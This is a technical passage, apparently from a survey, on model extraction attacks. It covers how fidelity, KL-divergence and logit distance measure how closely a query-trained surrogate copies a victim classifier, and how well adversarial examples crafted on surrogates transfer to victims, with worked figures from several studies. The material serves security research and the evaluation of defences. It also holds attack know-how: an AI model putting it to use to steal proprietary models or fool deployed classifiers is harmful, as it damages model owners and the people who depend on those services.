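No single threshold suits every task, because some fidelities are much easier to reach than others. As shown earlier, two models that are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of inputs even without copying. Zhao and colleagues' attacks on two commercial services that screen images show a similar problem. One service sorts images into five classes, such as "safe" and "drug", and the other only decides whether an image is safe for work. These are the fidelities after a few hundred queries:

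| Service | Queries | Randomly chosen queries | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes | 240 | 73.5% | 83.4% |
| Two classes | 360 | 48.5% | 84.1% |

The best method has almost the same fidelity on both services, and both results would pass a threshold of 0.8. But the method is ten points better than a simple attack on the first service, and 36 points better on the second than an attack that did no better than a coin toss.

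A fidelity threshold is easier to defend if it comes from what the user needs. The accuracies of the victim and the surrogate can differ by at most 1 − F, where F is the fidelity, so if the victim's accuracy is a, the surrogate's is at least a − (1 − F). If the victim is 95.75% accurate and the user needs at least 90%, a fidelity of 94.25% is enough to guarantee it. A fidelity of 90% guarantees only 85.75%, which would allow the surrogate more than three times as many mistakes as the victim.

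Fidelity thresholds are also useful for comparing methods by the number of queries they need to reach the same fidelity, as Oksuz and colleagues recommend. Any reasonable threshold will do, because the comparison doesn't assume that a surrogate becomes a clone on reaching it.

### A surrogate with 88.79% fidelity

An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows how much remains unknown when fidelity is in this range. Their victim classified 95.75% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The outsider had the victim's 50,000 training images without labels and queried the victim on only 250 of them. The surrogate was trained with a method called MixMatch, using those 250 outputs and the surrogate's own predictions for the other images. It reached 87.98% accuracy and 88.79% fidelity.

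If the two models' errors were independent, these accuracies would already produce about 84.3% agreement, so the chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.29. The fidelity figure therefore does not show that the surrogate captured almost nine-tenths of the victim's behaviour. The two accuracies also limit fidelity to a narrow range, between 83.7% and 92.2%.

How many of the victim's errors does the surrogate repeat? The three published figures don't give the answer, but they do set limits on it. On the 10,000 test images:

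1. The victim is wrong on 425 images and the surrogate on 1,202. They agree on 8,879 and disagree on 1,121.
2. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong with the same answer. The surrogate is right on only 8,798 images, so at least 8,879 − 8,798 = 81 agreements must be shared errors. That is 19% of the victim's 425 errors.
3. Let s be the number of shared errors. The victim then makes 425 − s other errors and the surrogate 1,202 − s. If these all fall on different images, each causes one disagreement, so 425 + 1,202 − 2s = 1,121 and s = 253. That is 60% of the victim's errors.
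4. If the models sometimes give different wrong answers to the same image, two errors cause only one disagreement, and s has to be smaller. So 253 is the maximum.

The surrogate therefore repeats between 19% and 60% of the victim's errors, and fidelity alone can't narrow that range. These limits are approximate for any one surrogate because the published figures summarise five training runs. By the same calculation, the surrogate matches between 90% and 92% of the victim's correct answers. Fidelity thus provides a lot of information about the answers that any competent model would give, but little about the mistakes that could distinguish a copy from another good classifier. Even 19% is far more than the 1.3% that independent errors would produce, but images that are hard for every model could explain much of the difference.

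The same experiment with more queries gives these results, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

| Queries | Surrogate accuracy | Fidelity | Chance-corrected | Victim's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 87.98% | 88.79% | 0.29 | 19–60% |
| 1,000 | 90.63% | 91.39% | 0.35 | 18–59% |
| 4,000 | 93.29% | 93.99% | 0.44 | 16–58% |

Fidelity rises by more than five points, but the limits on shared errors hardly change. The chance-corrected score also rises, but the highest score that the two accuracies permit rises from 0.51 to 0.77, and the surrogate reaches 57% of that maximum in both cases. The extra queries clearly made the surrogate better at the task, but these figures don't show that it became better at copying the victim's mistakes.

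*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) introduced joint accuracy, the share of inputs that both models get right. Subtracting it from fidelity gives the share of inputs on which both models make the same mistake. In the 250-query case, joint accuracy must lie between 86.26% and 87.98%, and knowing its exact value would reduce the range of 19% to 60% to a single value.

The team attacked three CIFAR-10 victims, with accuracies from 91.76% to 97.14%, using 180 combinations of surrogate design, data and query strategy on each. Surrogates reproduced the victims' correct answers much better than their errors, so stronger attackers reached high fidelity more easily against the more accurate victims. A surrogate that matches 98% of its victim's correct answers and 30% of its errors would have a fidelity of 96.1% with the most accurate of the three victims and 92.4% with the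 least accurate, even though it copies both equally well.

### Surrogates with similar fidelity can give different answers

Two surrogates can have the same fidelity and still disagree about individual people or images. This is an example of multiplicity, where many models score about equally well but give different outputs for individual inputs. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) measured how much surrogates with high fidelity can disagree in this way.

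They used seven classification tasks. Three used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, had a job, or had stayed in the same home for a year. Three used medical images (chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal scans), and one classified financial text as positive or negative. For each task, they trained the victim on 60% of the data, used 20% for the attack and kept 20% for testing.

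The team copied each victim with two methods. Knockoff Nets selects queries during training, using a reward based on the training loss. Prediction-API stealing sends a set of inputs to the victim and trains the surrogate on the probabilities the victim returns. Every surrogate had the same architecture as its victim, which makes a close copy easier.

Ideally, the team would have examined every surrogate that performs about as well as the one they extracted. These form the Rashomon set, defined as all models whose error is within a small margin ε of a reference model's error. Nobody can list all of them for a neural network, so the team sampled variants of each surrogate using dropout, which randomly disables a small part of the network. They sampled 5,000 variants, or 500 for the text task, at each dropout rate from 1% to 10%.

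They then compared the variants h with the reference surrogate h₀ on n test inputs, using two main measures:

Discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that any one variant changes. Ambiguity is the share of inputs for which at least one variant gives a different answer. For example, if there are ten patients and each of three variants changes the diagnosis of a different one, discrepancy is 10% and ambiguity is 30%.

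The results for four of the tasks were:

| Task | Dropout | Fidelity to victim | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1–10% | about 0.96 | 0.30–0.74 | below 0.044 |
| Employment | 1–3% | about 0.94 or higher | 0.28–0.65 | 0.038–0.05 |
| Income | 1–3% | mostly above 0.85 | 0.20–0.74 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Same home | 1–3% | above 0.94 | 0.40–1.00 | close to 0 |

The chest X-rays are the clearest case, because fidelity stayed close to 0.96 at every dropout rate, so the variants were not simply bad copies. Yet about 30% of X-rays received a different diagnosis from at least one variant at the lowest rate, and more than 70% did at the highest. On the financial text, fidelity stayed between 0.92 and 0.95, while ambiguity rose from about 0.14 at the lowest dropout rate to 0.32 at a rate of 3%.

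The variants' probabilities also differed. The team calculated a third measure, Rashomon capacity, which is larger when these probabilities differ more. For income surrogates made by prediction-API stealing, it rose from 0.22 to 0.69 as the dropout rate increased.

The ambiguity figures are less alarming than they sound, because an input counts as ambiguous if just one of 5,000 variants changes its answer. If each variant had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing a given answer, the chance that at least one would change it is over 99%. This is how ambiguity on the "same home" task could reach 1.00 while discrepancy stayed close to 0. Discrepancy is more useful for someone who has one surrogate and wants to know how different an equally good one might be. On the X-rays, even the most different variant changed fewer than one answer in 20.

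### Who receives the different answers

A surrogate with high fidelity can still treat one group of people very differently from the victim if its few disagreements all affect that group. Suppose a bank's model decides on 10,000 loan applications, 1,000 of them from a minority group, and approves half of the applications from that group and half of the rest. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it refuses the 500 minority applicants whom the victim approved. Its fidelity is 95%, but its approval rate for the minority group is zero, compared with the victim's 50%.

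Baltz and colleagues checked for such effects on the census tasks by comparing predictions for people recorded as White with those for people recorded as Black or African American. They used four measures:

- statistical parity, the difference in how often the model gives each group a positive prediction
- equal opportunity, the difference among people whose correct label is positive
- predictive equality, the difference among people whose correct label is negative
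- equalized odds, the sum of the previous two

The gaps between the groups varied noticeably among variants of the income and employment surrogates, especially the gaps in statistical parity and equal opportunity under prediction-API stealing. They varied less for the "same home" task. Two surrogates with similar fidelity can therefore differ in how they treat the groups.

The study has important limits because dropout covers only models close to one surrogate, and the team made only one surrogate per method for each task. They argue that their estimates are therefore conservative, since surrogates with other architectures would probably differ more, which is plausible but not tested in the experiments. It would be more direct to extract many surrogates separately and compare them.

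The study also has no control. The team applied dropout only to the surrogates, but a network trained on ordinary labels would also show some ambiguity under dropout. The results show that surrogates with high fidelity can still give different answers, but not how much of this difference comes from copying through queries.

### A substitute for similar inputs

The safest use for a surrogate with 85% to 90% fidelity is as a substitute for the victim on inputs like those in the reference set. How good a substitute it is depends on which model, if either, is right when they disagree. In the 250-query CIFAR-10 case, for every 10,000 images, the surrogate is wrong on between 777 and 949 that the victim gets right, and it corrects at most 172 of the victim's errors. The net result is 777 more wrong answers, which makes the surrogate's error rate almost three times the victim's.

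A surrogate with this fidelity may be good enough for someone who wants to sort a photo collection without paying for a service, but not for a task where each mistake would be expensive.

The surrogate is much less suitable for predicting what the victim will do in an unusual case, because models agree most easily on typical inputs. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the Fashion-MNIST test images by typicality in several ways. Under the two rankings that tracked agreement best, nearly all of their 90 models gave the same answers on roughly the most typical half of the images. If a surrogate with 88.8% fidelity matched its victim on all of that half, it would match on only 77.6% of the rest. A user who asks about an unusual case should expect a match rate closer to 77.6% than to 88.8%.

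### Fidelity and the transfer of adversarial examples

Adversarial examples should transfer better from a closer copy. When Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of some small networks almost exactly, with fidelities of 99.3% or more, all the adversarial examples they made on those copies fooled the victims. Between 85% and 90%, fidelity is a much weaker guide to how well adversarial examples will transfer.

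Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, provide an unusually direct comparison. Their victim was a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. It recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They copied it with four attacks that saw only labels and could make up to 102,400 queries, then altered 1,000 test images to fool each surrogate. The table gives the share of altered images on which the victim changed its answer, and the share on which it gave the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted:

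| How the attack made new queries | Fidelity | Any change | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes in brightness | 88.1% | 34.6% | 4.9% |
| One step that increased the surrogate's error | 90.3% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Several smaller steps of this kind | 90.9% | 34.2% | 3.7% |
| Steps towards randomly chosen classes | 91.3% | 69.4% | 15.4% |

The fidelities differ by only 3.2 points, but the success rate ranges from about a quarter to more than two-thirds. The attack that explored the regions of all ten classes did best, perhaps because its surrogate had learned more about the boundaries between classes. Ordinary test images are a poor test of this because most of them lie well inside their class.

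The spiking network converts each image into random pulses, so it may give different answers for the same image. On ordinary test images, it gave its most frequent answer 99.7% of the time, so this randomness hardly affects the fidelities. But random changes of answer on the altered images may have inflated the transfer figures.

Moshruba and Parsa also repeated the one-step attack but asked about each image five times and kept the most common answer. Fidelity stayed at 90.2%, but the share of altered images that changed the victim's answer rose from 24.5% to 63.6%, and the share that produced the intended answer rose from 1.9% to 12.0%. Fidelity alone would not have shown any difference between the two surrogates.

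Over a wider range, fidelity and transfer tend to rise together. When Moshruba and Parsa attacked an ordinary network on the same digits, altered images from the two surrogates with fidelities of 96% and 98% fooled it 53% and 71% of the time. For the two surrogates with fidelities of 83% and 87%, the rates were 25% and 12%.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, using surrogates trained with 2,000 queries. The surrogates differed in how they had learned from unlabelled images beforehand. BAE and DAE learned by reconstructing images, and SimCLR and MoCo by telling similar images from different ones. The adversarial examples came from FGSM, with a maximum change per pixel of ε:

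| Method | Fidelity | Victim fooled, ε = 0.06 | Victim fooled, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 41.3% | 58.6% | 88.7% |
| DAE | 45.0% | 50.8% | 86.5% |
| SimCLR | 70.2% | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| MoCo | 76.4% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

With small changes to the images, the two better copies are far more useful to an attacker than the two worse ones, but the six-point gap between SimCLR and MoCo makes no difference. With larger changes, even a surrogate that agrees with the victim on 41% of images produces examples that fool the victim 89% of the time. The relation between fidelity and attack success also depends on the task. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the MoCo surrogate had a similar fidelity of 74.5%, but its examples fooled the victim only 32.8% of the time at ε = 0.06.

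Other factors can change how well adversarial examples transfer even if fidelity stays the same. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, notes that transfer is higher when the surrogate and the victim share an architecture. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), researchers tested examples from two surrogates with different random weights on 100 other models and found noticeable differences in how well they transferred. A fidelity of 85% to 90% therefore makes transfer plausible, but an attacker or a defender who needs the transfer rate has to measure it.

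### Robustness and calibration

Surrogates with similar fidelity can differ in how well they resist adversarial examples. Khaled and colleagues copied several classifiers of house-number photographs, some of which had been trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. With 50,000 queries, the surrogates of the robust victims had fidelities of 84.6% to 87.4%, and the surrogate of the ordinary victim had 84.8%. The surrogates of the robust victims still resisted adversarial examples better.

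The team concluded that robustness passes from victim to surrogate. They attribute this result partly to the adversarial examples having targeted the victims, so their test may overstate how robust the surrogates are. Examples made to fool a surrogate directly would be a harder test.

Surrogates with the same fidelity can also differ in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the CIFAR-10 victim is well calibrated, so that its average confidence equals its accuracy of 95.75%. If the 250-query surrogate had the same average confidence, it would be overconfident by almost eight percentage points, since it is right only 87.98% of the time. There is little evidence on how calibration varies with fidelity, and Baltz and colleagues list calibration, robustness and adversarial transfer as open questions.

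### Checks to add

The evaluator should first add a breakdown of the disagreements by class and by any group of people the decisions affect. Each group needs enough inputs. With 200 people in a group and a fidelity of 88%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so a small difference between groups may be chance. For decisions about people, the evaluator should also compare the rates of positive decisions under the two models, because fidelity can be equal in two groups even if the surrogate refuses people in one whom the victim approved and approves people in the other whom the victim refused.

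If the victim returns probabilities, the evaluator can also sort the disagreements by the victim's confidence. Suppose two surrogates each disagree with the victim on 12% of inputs. The first disagrees mainly where the victim's confidence is below 60%, so it has probably learned the clear cases and differs on borderline ones. The second often disagrees where the victim's confidence is above 95%, so it has missed some clear cases. Those disagreements are more serious for most uses, and looking at the inputs may show what kind of query was missing from the surrogate's training data.

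With correct labels, the evaluator can count shared errors directly. This requires a large reference set because accurate victims make few mistakes. The CIFAR-10 victim made 425 errors on 10,000 images, so if the surrogate repeated 40% of them, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. With 1,000 images, the victim would make only about 42 errors, and the margin would grow to about 15 points. The evaluator still needs a control model to show how many of the same errors a model would make without copying the victim.

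The last check is to test the surrogate on its intended use. For a replacement service, that means measuring accuracy on the new user's own inputs and counting the most serious mistakes. For membership inference, Jagielski and colleagues point out that the surrogate should closely reproduce the victim's confidence, so KL-divergence is more relevant than label agreement.

For adversarial examples, the evaluator should measure how often they transfer to the victim when the changes are the size an attacker would use, and repeat the test with examples made on a control model. If examples made on the surrogate fool the victim 65% of the time and examples made on the control fool it 60% of the time, copying the victim has helped the attacker very little.

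## What matching outputs say about weights and internal representations

Fidelity and KL-divergence compare the outputs of two models on a finite set of inputs. A good score alone does not show that the surrogate would match the victim on every input, that it has the same weights, or that it represents its inputs in the same way. Extra assumptions or measurements can sometimes justify these conclusions.

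### From tested inputs to every input

Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 inputs at random and the surrogate matches the victim on all of them. If the true rate of disagreement is r, the chance of this happening is (1 − r)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.03%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 0.03%. For N inputs with no disagreements, this upper limit is roughly 3/N.

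A surrogate at that limit would still disagree with the victim about 300 times a day in a service that handles a million queries a day. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for disagreements. Even 0.03% of a large input space is a huge number of inputs. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so nobody can test them all.

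The network described at the start, which returns zero everywhere except in a tiny pocket, shows how badly random testing can fail. Jagielski and colleagues build it from ReLUs (rectified linear units), a very common component of neural networks. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Three of them can form a tent:

T(x) = ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)

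T is 0 up to x = 0.4, rises to 0.1 at x = 0.5, falls back to 0 at x = 0.6 and stays there. Multiplying T by 10 gives this tent-shaped function a height of 1. The full network has one such tent for each of k features. It adds the k tent values, subtracts k − 1 and applies another ReLU. No tent is higher than 1, so the result can be positive only if every feature lies inside its own tent.

Moving the tents moves the pocket where the network's output is nonzero. If each of the k features can take p values, the pocket can sit in pᵏ non-overlapping places, and each gives a different network. A query that returns zero rules out at most one of them, so in the worst case an outsider needs about pᵏ queries to identify the victim network. An evaluator who tests a copy on random inputs can miss the pocket for the same reason.

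### Testing equivalence with the weights in hand

Someone with both models' weights could look for differences directly instead of sampling inputs. Jagielski and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard in general. A fast method that always worked would also solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. With the list 4, 9, 15 and 22, a target of 24 is possible (9 + 15) but a target of 20 isn't. The proof turns any such puzzle into a pair of networks:

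1. The first network always returns 0.
2. The second has one on/off input for each number on the list and uses the numbers as weights, so it computes the total of the numbers switched on.
3. Three ReLUs form a narrow tent around the target. The second network returns something other than 0 only if the total hits the target exactly.
4. The two networks are therefore equivalent if and only if the puzzle has no solution.

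With 100 numbers, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of inputs. Even when the weights are known, any quick method for telling whether the networks ever differ would also solve the puzzle quickly.

The difficulty of testing whether two networks are equivalent depends on the inputs allowed and on the networks' depth. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions where its output is a linear function of the input. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that there is a fast way to check whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear region. This also gives a fast equivalence test for two such networks when their inputs can be any real numbers. Subtracting one from the other gives a third network with one hidden layer, and the original two are equivalent only if the third has a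 single region and returns 0 throughout. The subset-sum network also has one hidden layer, but it is hard to check because its inputs must be exactly on or off. With two or more hidden layers, testing equivalence is hard even when the inputs can be any real numbers.

Allowing approximate equivalence doesn't make the problem easier. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether two ReLU networks' outputs ever differ by at least a chosen amount ε. Top-1 equivalence, the counterpart of fidelity, requires the networks to give the same top answer on every input in a region. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) points out that this case needs its own argument, because a counterexample must give a different class a strictly higher score. The paper proves that a strict version of the underlying verification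 problem is also NP-complete.

These are worst-case results, and networks built to encode a puzzle are unusual. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives a fast equivalence test for a class of networks with two hidden layers, as long as the weights contain no special coincidences such as exact cancellations. For larger networks, an evaluator can usually only make a statement about sampled inputs, such as "at most 0.03% disagreement on data like these, with 95% confidence".

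### From the function to the weights

As noted earlier, different weights can produce identical outputs. A single ReLU is enough to show why:

3·ReLU(2x + 1) = 0.3·ReLU(20x + 10)

On the right, the weight and constant inside the ReLU are ten times as large, and the weight outside is a tenth as large. The two sides are equal because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Here c is 10, so ReLU(20x + 10) equals 10·ReLU(2x + 1), and multiplying that by 0.3 gives 3·ReLU(2x + 1). At x = 1 both sides equal 9, and at x = −1 both equal 0. Any positive c would work, so infinitely many sets of weights compute this function. A negative c would not work, because ReLU(−2x − 1) is 0 wherever ReLU(2x + 1) is positive.

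The order of the neurons in a layer doesn't matter either. In 3·ReLU(2x + 1) + 5·ReLU(x − 4), swapping the two terms leaves the sum unchanged. In a larger network, neurons in the same layer can swap places as long as each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders. Jagielski and colleagues add that a network can contain dead neurons, which never affect the output, so networks with different numbers of neurons can compute the same function.

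*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) also describes reordering and rescaling in convolutional layers and residual blocks, which are common in image classifiers. Some networks allow sign flips as well. In a tanh network, for instance, reversing the signs of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

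In deeper networks, one layer can hide what happens in another, as in this example:

ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5)

Both sides are 0 up to x = 1 and equal x − 1 after that. The inner ReLU switches on at 0 on the left and at −0.5 on the right, but the outer ReLU is off at both points, so this difference doesn't affect the output. No rescaling or reordering turns one set of weights into the other. Gegenfurtner and colleagues study this mechanism in networks with two hidden layers. They also construct networks whose overall function doesn't determine the weights up to rescaling and reordering, even though the function of each pair of neighbouring layers would determine that pair's weights to that extent.

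It is still partly unknown how common such extra freedom is. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways it can arise. It also proves that, if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a sizeable set of weight settings has no freedom beyond rescaling and reordering. Even in this best case, outputs identify only a class of equivalent networks, and a surrogate with 100% fidelity on every possible input could be any of them.

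Under narrower conditions, weights and fidelity are related. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, consider very wide networks and a surrogate that has the same architecture and starting weights as its victim. The output of such a network is approximately its output before training plus a linear function of Δ, the change in its weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Δ · ∇f₀(x)

Both models share f₀ and its gradient ∇f₀, so any difference between their outputs comes from differences in their weight changes. The team derived a measure of the distance between these changes and found that it correlated with how easily attacks could copy a model, across 16 architectures and five data sets. Combined with the victim's accuracy, the measure identified which of two models was easier to copy in up to 89.6% of comparisons. But this method predicts fidelity from the weights. An outsider who knows only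 the fidelity can't work backwards to the weights, and normally wouldn't have the victim's starting weights either.

### How researchers judge weight recovery

In some attacks, the attacker tries to recover the victim's weights directly instead of training a surrogate on its outputs. Even a perfectly recovered model may have its neurons in a different order and at different scales from the victim's, so researchers match up the neurons and compare ratios of weights rather than raw values.

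*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual criteria for judging recovered weights. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights by the first weight gives its signature. For example, the weights (2, −4, 6) and (1, −2, 3) both have the signature (1, −2, 3), so recovering either is equally good. The weights (−2, 4, −6) also have this signature, but a neuron with those weights would switch on for the opposite inputs. An attack must therefore also recover each neuron's overall sign, and researchers count the correct signs separately.

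The third criterion is numerical precision. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the first layer of small digit classifiers to an average precision of 23 bits, or about one part in eight million. For networks of similar size, their average weight error was 0.0000009, compared with 0.0025 for an earlier attack that measured hardware signals. They also checked fidelity and found that the recovered networks matched the smaller victims on all 10,000 test images and disagreed with the largest, which had 100,000 weights, on only two.

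High average precision doesn't guarantee high fidelity. About one in 10,000 of the estimates in this attack was badly wrong. A single wrong weight would do little harm, but the attack used it to calculate the neuron's constant term, and a wrong constant affects the neuron's result on every input. In the worst case, a recovered network with 128 neurons had a fidelity of 80%. When the team kept the recovered first-layer weights and used training to correct the constants and the final layer, fidelity rose to 99.75%. A report on weight recovery should give the largest errors and the fidelity as well as the average precision.

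Foerster and colleagues also criticise how earlier papers compared attacks. Some compared results on models trained on random data with results on models trained on standard image collections, or compared models of different sizes and depths. One influential attack had been tested only on recovering signs. Their own tests cover the whole recovery, which took 98 minutes for a digit classifier with 16,721 parameters and two hidden layers, compared with at least 150 minutes for earlier methods.

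### When equal outputs determine the representation

A representation is the internal vector that a network computes from an input before producing an output. Some people care more about a surrogate's representations than its outputs. An engineer may hope that a smaller copy preserves concepts researchers have found inside the original, and an attacker may look for private attributes that the victim learned without anyone intending it.

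The last representation is the easiest to analyse. Many networks, including language models such as GPT-2, turn an input x into a vector f(x) and have a fixed vector g(y) for each possible answer y. The logit for an answer is the dot product of the two:

z_y(x) = f(x) · g(y)

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, use a known result about such models called linear identifiability. Suppose that two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have representations with m dimensions and give exactly the same probabilities for every input and answer. The argument has three steps:

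1. The ratio between the probabilities of two answers depends only on the gap between their logits. Choose a reference answer y₀. Equal probabilities then imply that f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every answer y.
2. Pick m answers whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. Build L′ from the second model in the same way. The equations from step 1 become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
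3. L is invertible, so f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. The matrix A is the same for every input.

The two representations are therefore the same up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch, even if the models have different architectures. If the representations also use all m dimensions, this transformation is invertible, and if a linear formula can extract a concept from one model's representation, an adjusted linear formula can extract it from the other's.

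Step 2 requires more possible answers than the representation has dimensions. GPT-2 easily satisfies this, with about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand dimensions, but a ten-class image classifier with a 512-dimensional representation doesn't. The result also requires the outputs to match exactly on all inputs, which can't be established by testing a sample.

### How KL can vanish while representations stay unrelated

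One might expect nearly equal probabilities to imply nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen and colleagues proved that they don't, if KL-divergence is the measure of closeness. They construct two models as follows:

1. In the first model, every answer's vector has the same length ρ but its own direction. The representation of each input points most nearly in the direction of its own answer's vector.
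2. The second model shuffles these vectors among the answers. Each input's representation moves with its answer, keeping the same angle to that answer's vector.
3. In both models, ρ increases while the representations of the inputs stay where they are. The gaps between logits grow, so both models put almost all the probability on the same answer.

In the first model, the cats might lie between the dogs and the horses, and in the second between the lorries and the ships. With a suitable shuffle, no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. The team measured this with the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if each representation is a linear transformation of the other and close to 0 if they have no linear relation:

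| ρ | KL (nats) | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

KL falls by a factor of almost 9,000 while the representations remain unrelated. Fidelity doesn't reveal the difference between the representations either, because the top answers match as ρ grows.

KL misses the difference because it weights each answer by the victim's probability. Suppose the victim is given a photo of a cat and assigns 99.89% to "cat", 0.1% to "dog" and 0.01% to "lorry", while the surrogate reverses the last two. The KL is only 0.002 nats, although the surrogate gives "lorry" ten times the probability of "dog". If both small probabilities were a thousand times smaller, KL would also be about a thousand times smaller, but the surrogate's ranking would be just as wrong. That ranking is part of the knowledge that distillation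 is meant to transfer.

Trained networks can show a similar rearrangement. Nielsen and colleagues trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other, between cars and horses. The models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. This pair shows that equally good models can arrange their classes differently. But the KL divergence between them was large, about 1.1 nats, so the pair doesn't show that the extreme case in the table arises in ordinary training.

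### Logit distance

The follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, looks for a measure of outputs that does guarantee similar representations. For each input, it centres both models' logits by subtracting their mean, because adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. With u(x) for the victim's centred logits and u′(x) for the surrogate's, the squared logit distance is:

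d² = average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

Here ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all answers. Every answer counts equally, however improbable it is. The logit distance for the cat photo is 3.3, and it stays at 3.3 when the two small probabilities become a thousand times smaller.

A small logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation:

Mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

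As before, m is the number of dimensions, and μ is the variance of the logits in the direction where they vary least, among the m directions that the representation can influence. If m is 10, μ is 4 and d² is 2, the correlation must be at least 0.95.

A small logit distance also guarantees a small KL, which is never more than d²/2. The reverse holds only if neither model ever gives any answer a probability below some τ:

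d² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL

With 100 classes, τ is at most 0.01, and even at that value the factor multiplying KL is about 8,500. A KL of 0.02 nats would therefore guarantee only that d² is at most 170, a bound far too loose to ensure any correlation in the example above. Guaranteeing that d² is at most 2 would require a KL below 0.00024 nats, or below one ten-millionth of a nat for a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues show that a better proof could not improve this dependence on τ by much.

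An evaluator can calculate the logit distance from either the logits or the full set of probabilities, since the centred logits equal the log-probabilities minus their mean. The top few probabilities aren't enough, and rounding very small probabilities can change the result greatly.

### Surrogates that match the answers but lose the concepts

To see whether this matters in practice, the team trained some surrogates to minimise KL and others to minimise logit distance. They used three data sets: an artificial task with seven classes, CIFAR-100, and SUB, a set of generated bird images in 33 classes. Each bird image also has one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The team trained the bird victims on both classes and attributes, and then tested whether a linear classifier could read the attribute from each surrogate's representation. The results are averages over 25 surrogates,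 five for each of five victims:

| Data | Surrogate minimised | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL | 99.9% | – | 0.58 |
| Artificial | squared logit distance | 99.9% | – | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | – | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | squared logit distance | 49.3% | – | 0.76 |
| SUB birds | KL | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| SUB birds | squared logit distance | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

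The bird victims had a class accuracy of 91% and an attribute accuracy of 92%. The KL-trained surrogates classified the birds slightly more accurately than their victims, but their representations contained almost no information about the attributes, which random guessing would get right 3% of the time. Fidelity would not have exposed this problem, because a victim with 91% class accuracy and a surrogate with 93% must agree on at least 84% of images.

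Minimising the absolute differences between logits instead of the squared differences gave an attribute accuracy of 75%. The bird surrogates had ten-dimensional representations like their victims, so having too few dimensions doesn't explain the loss of the attributes. When the team varied the surrogates' dimensions from two to ten, the KL-trained surrogates did badly on attributes at every size.

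On the artificial data and the bird data, surrogates trained on logit distance also had a lower KL than those trained on KL itself. The KL-trained surrogates had therefore not reached the lowest possible KL, and some of their failure may come from the training process rather than from what KL measures. The experiments also don't show whether large language models would lose concepts in the same way. The team notes that if the victim's tiny probabilities are mostly noise, a surrogate that matches its logits will learn the noise.

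### Similar representations with different answers

Internal similarity can also be high when fidelity is modest. Stanton and colleagues tested this with the small CIFAR-100 networks described earlier, whose surrogates matched the victim on about 77% of test images. They trained some surrogates from random starting weights and others from the weights the victim had before its own training. They then compared the networks' internal activations at three depths using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that reaches 1 when two representations differ only by a rotation or reflection and an overall change of scale:

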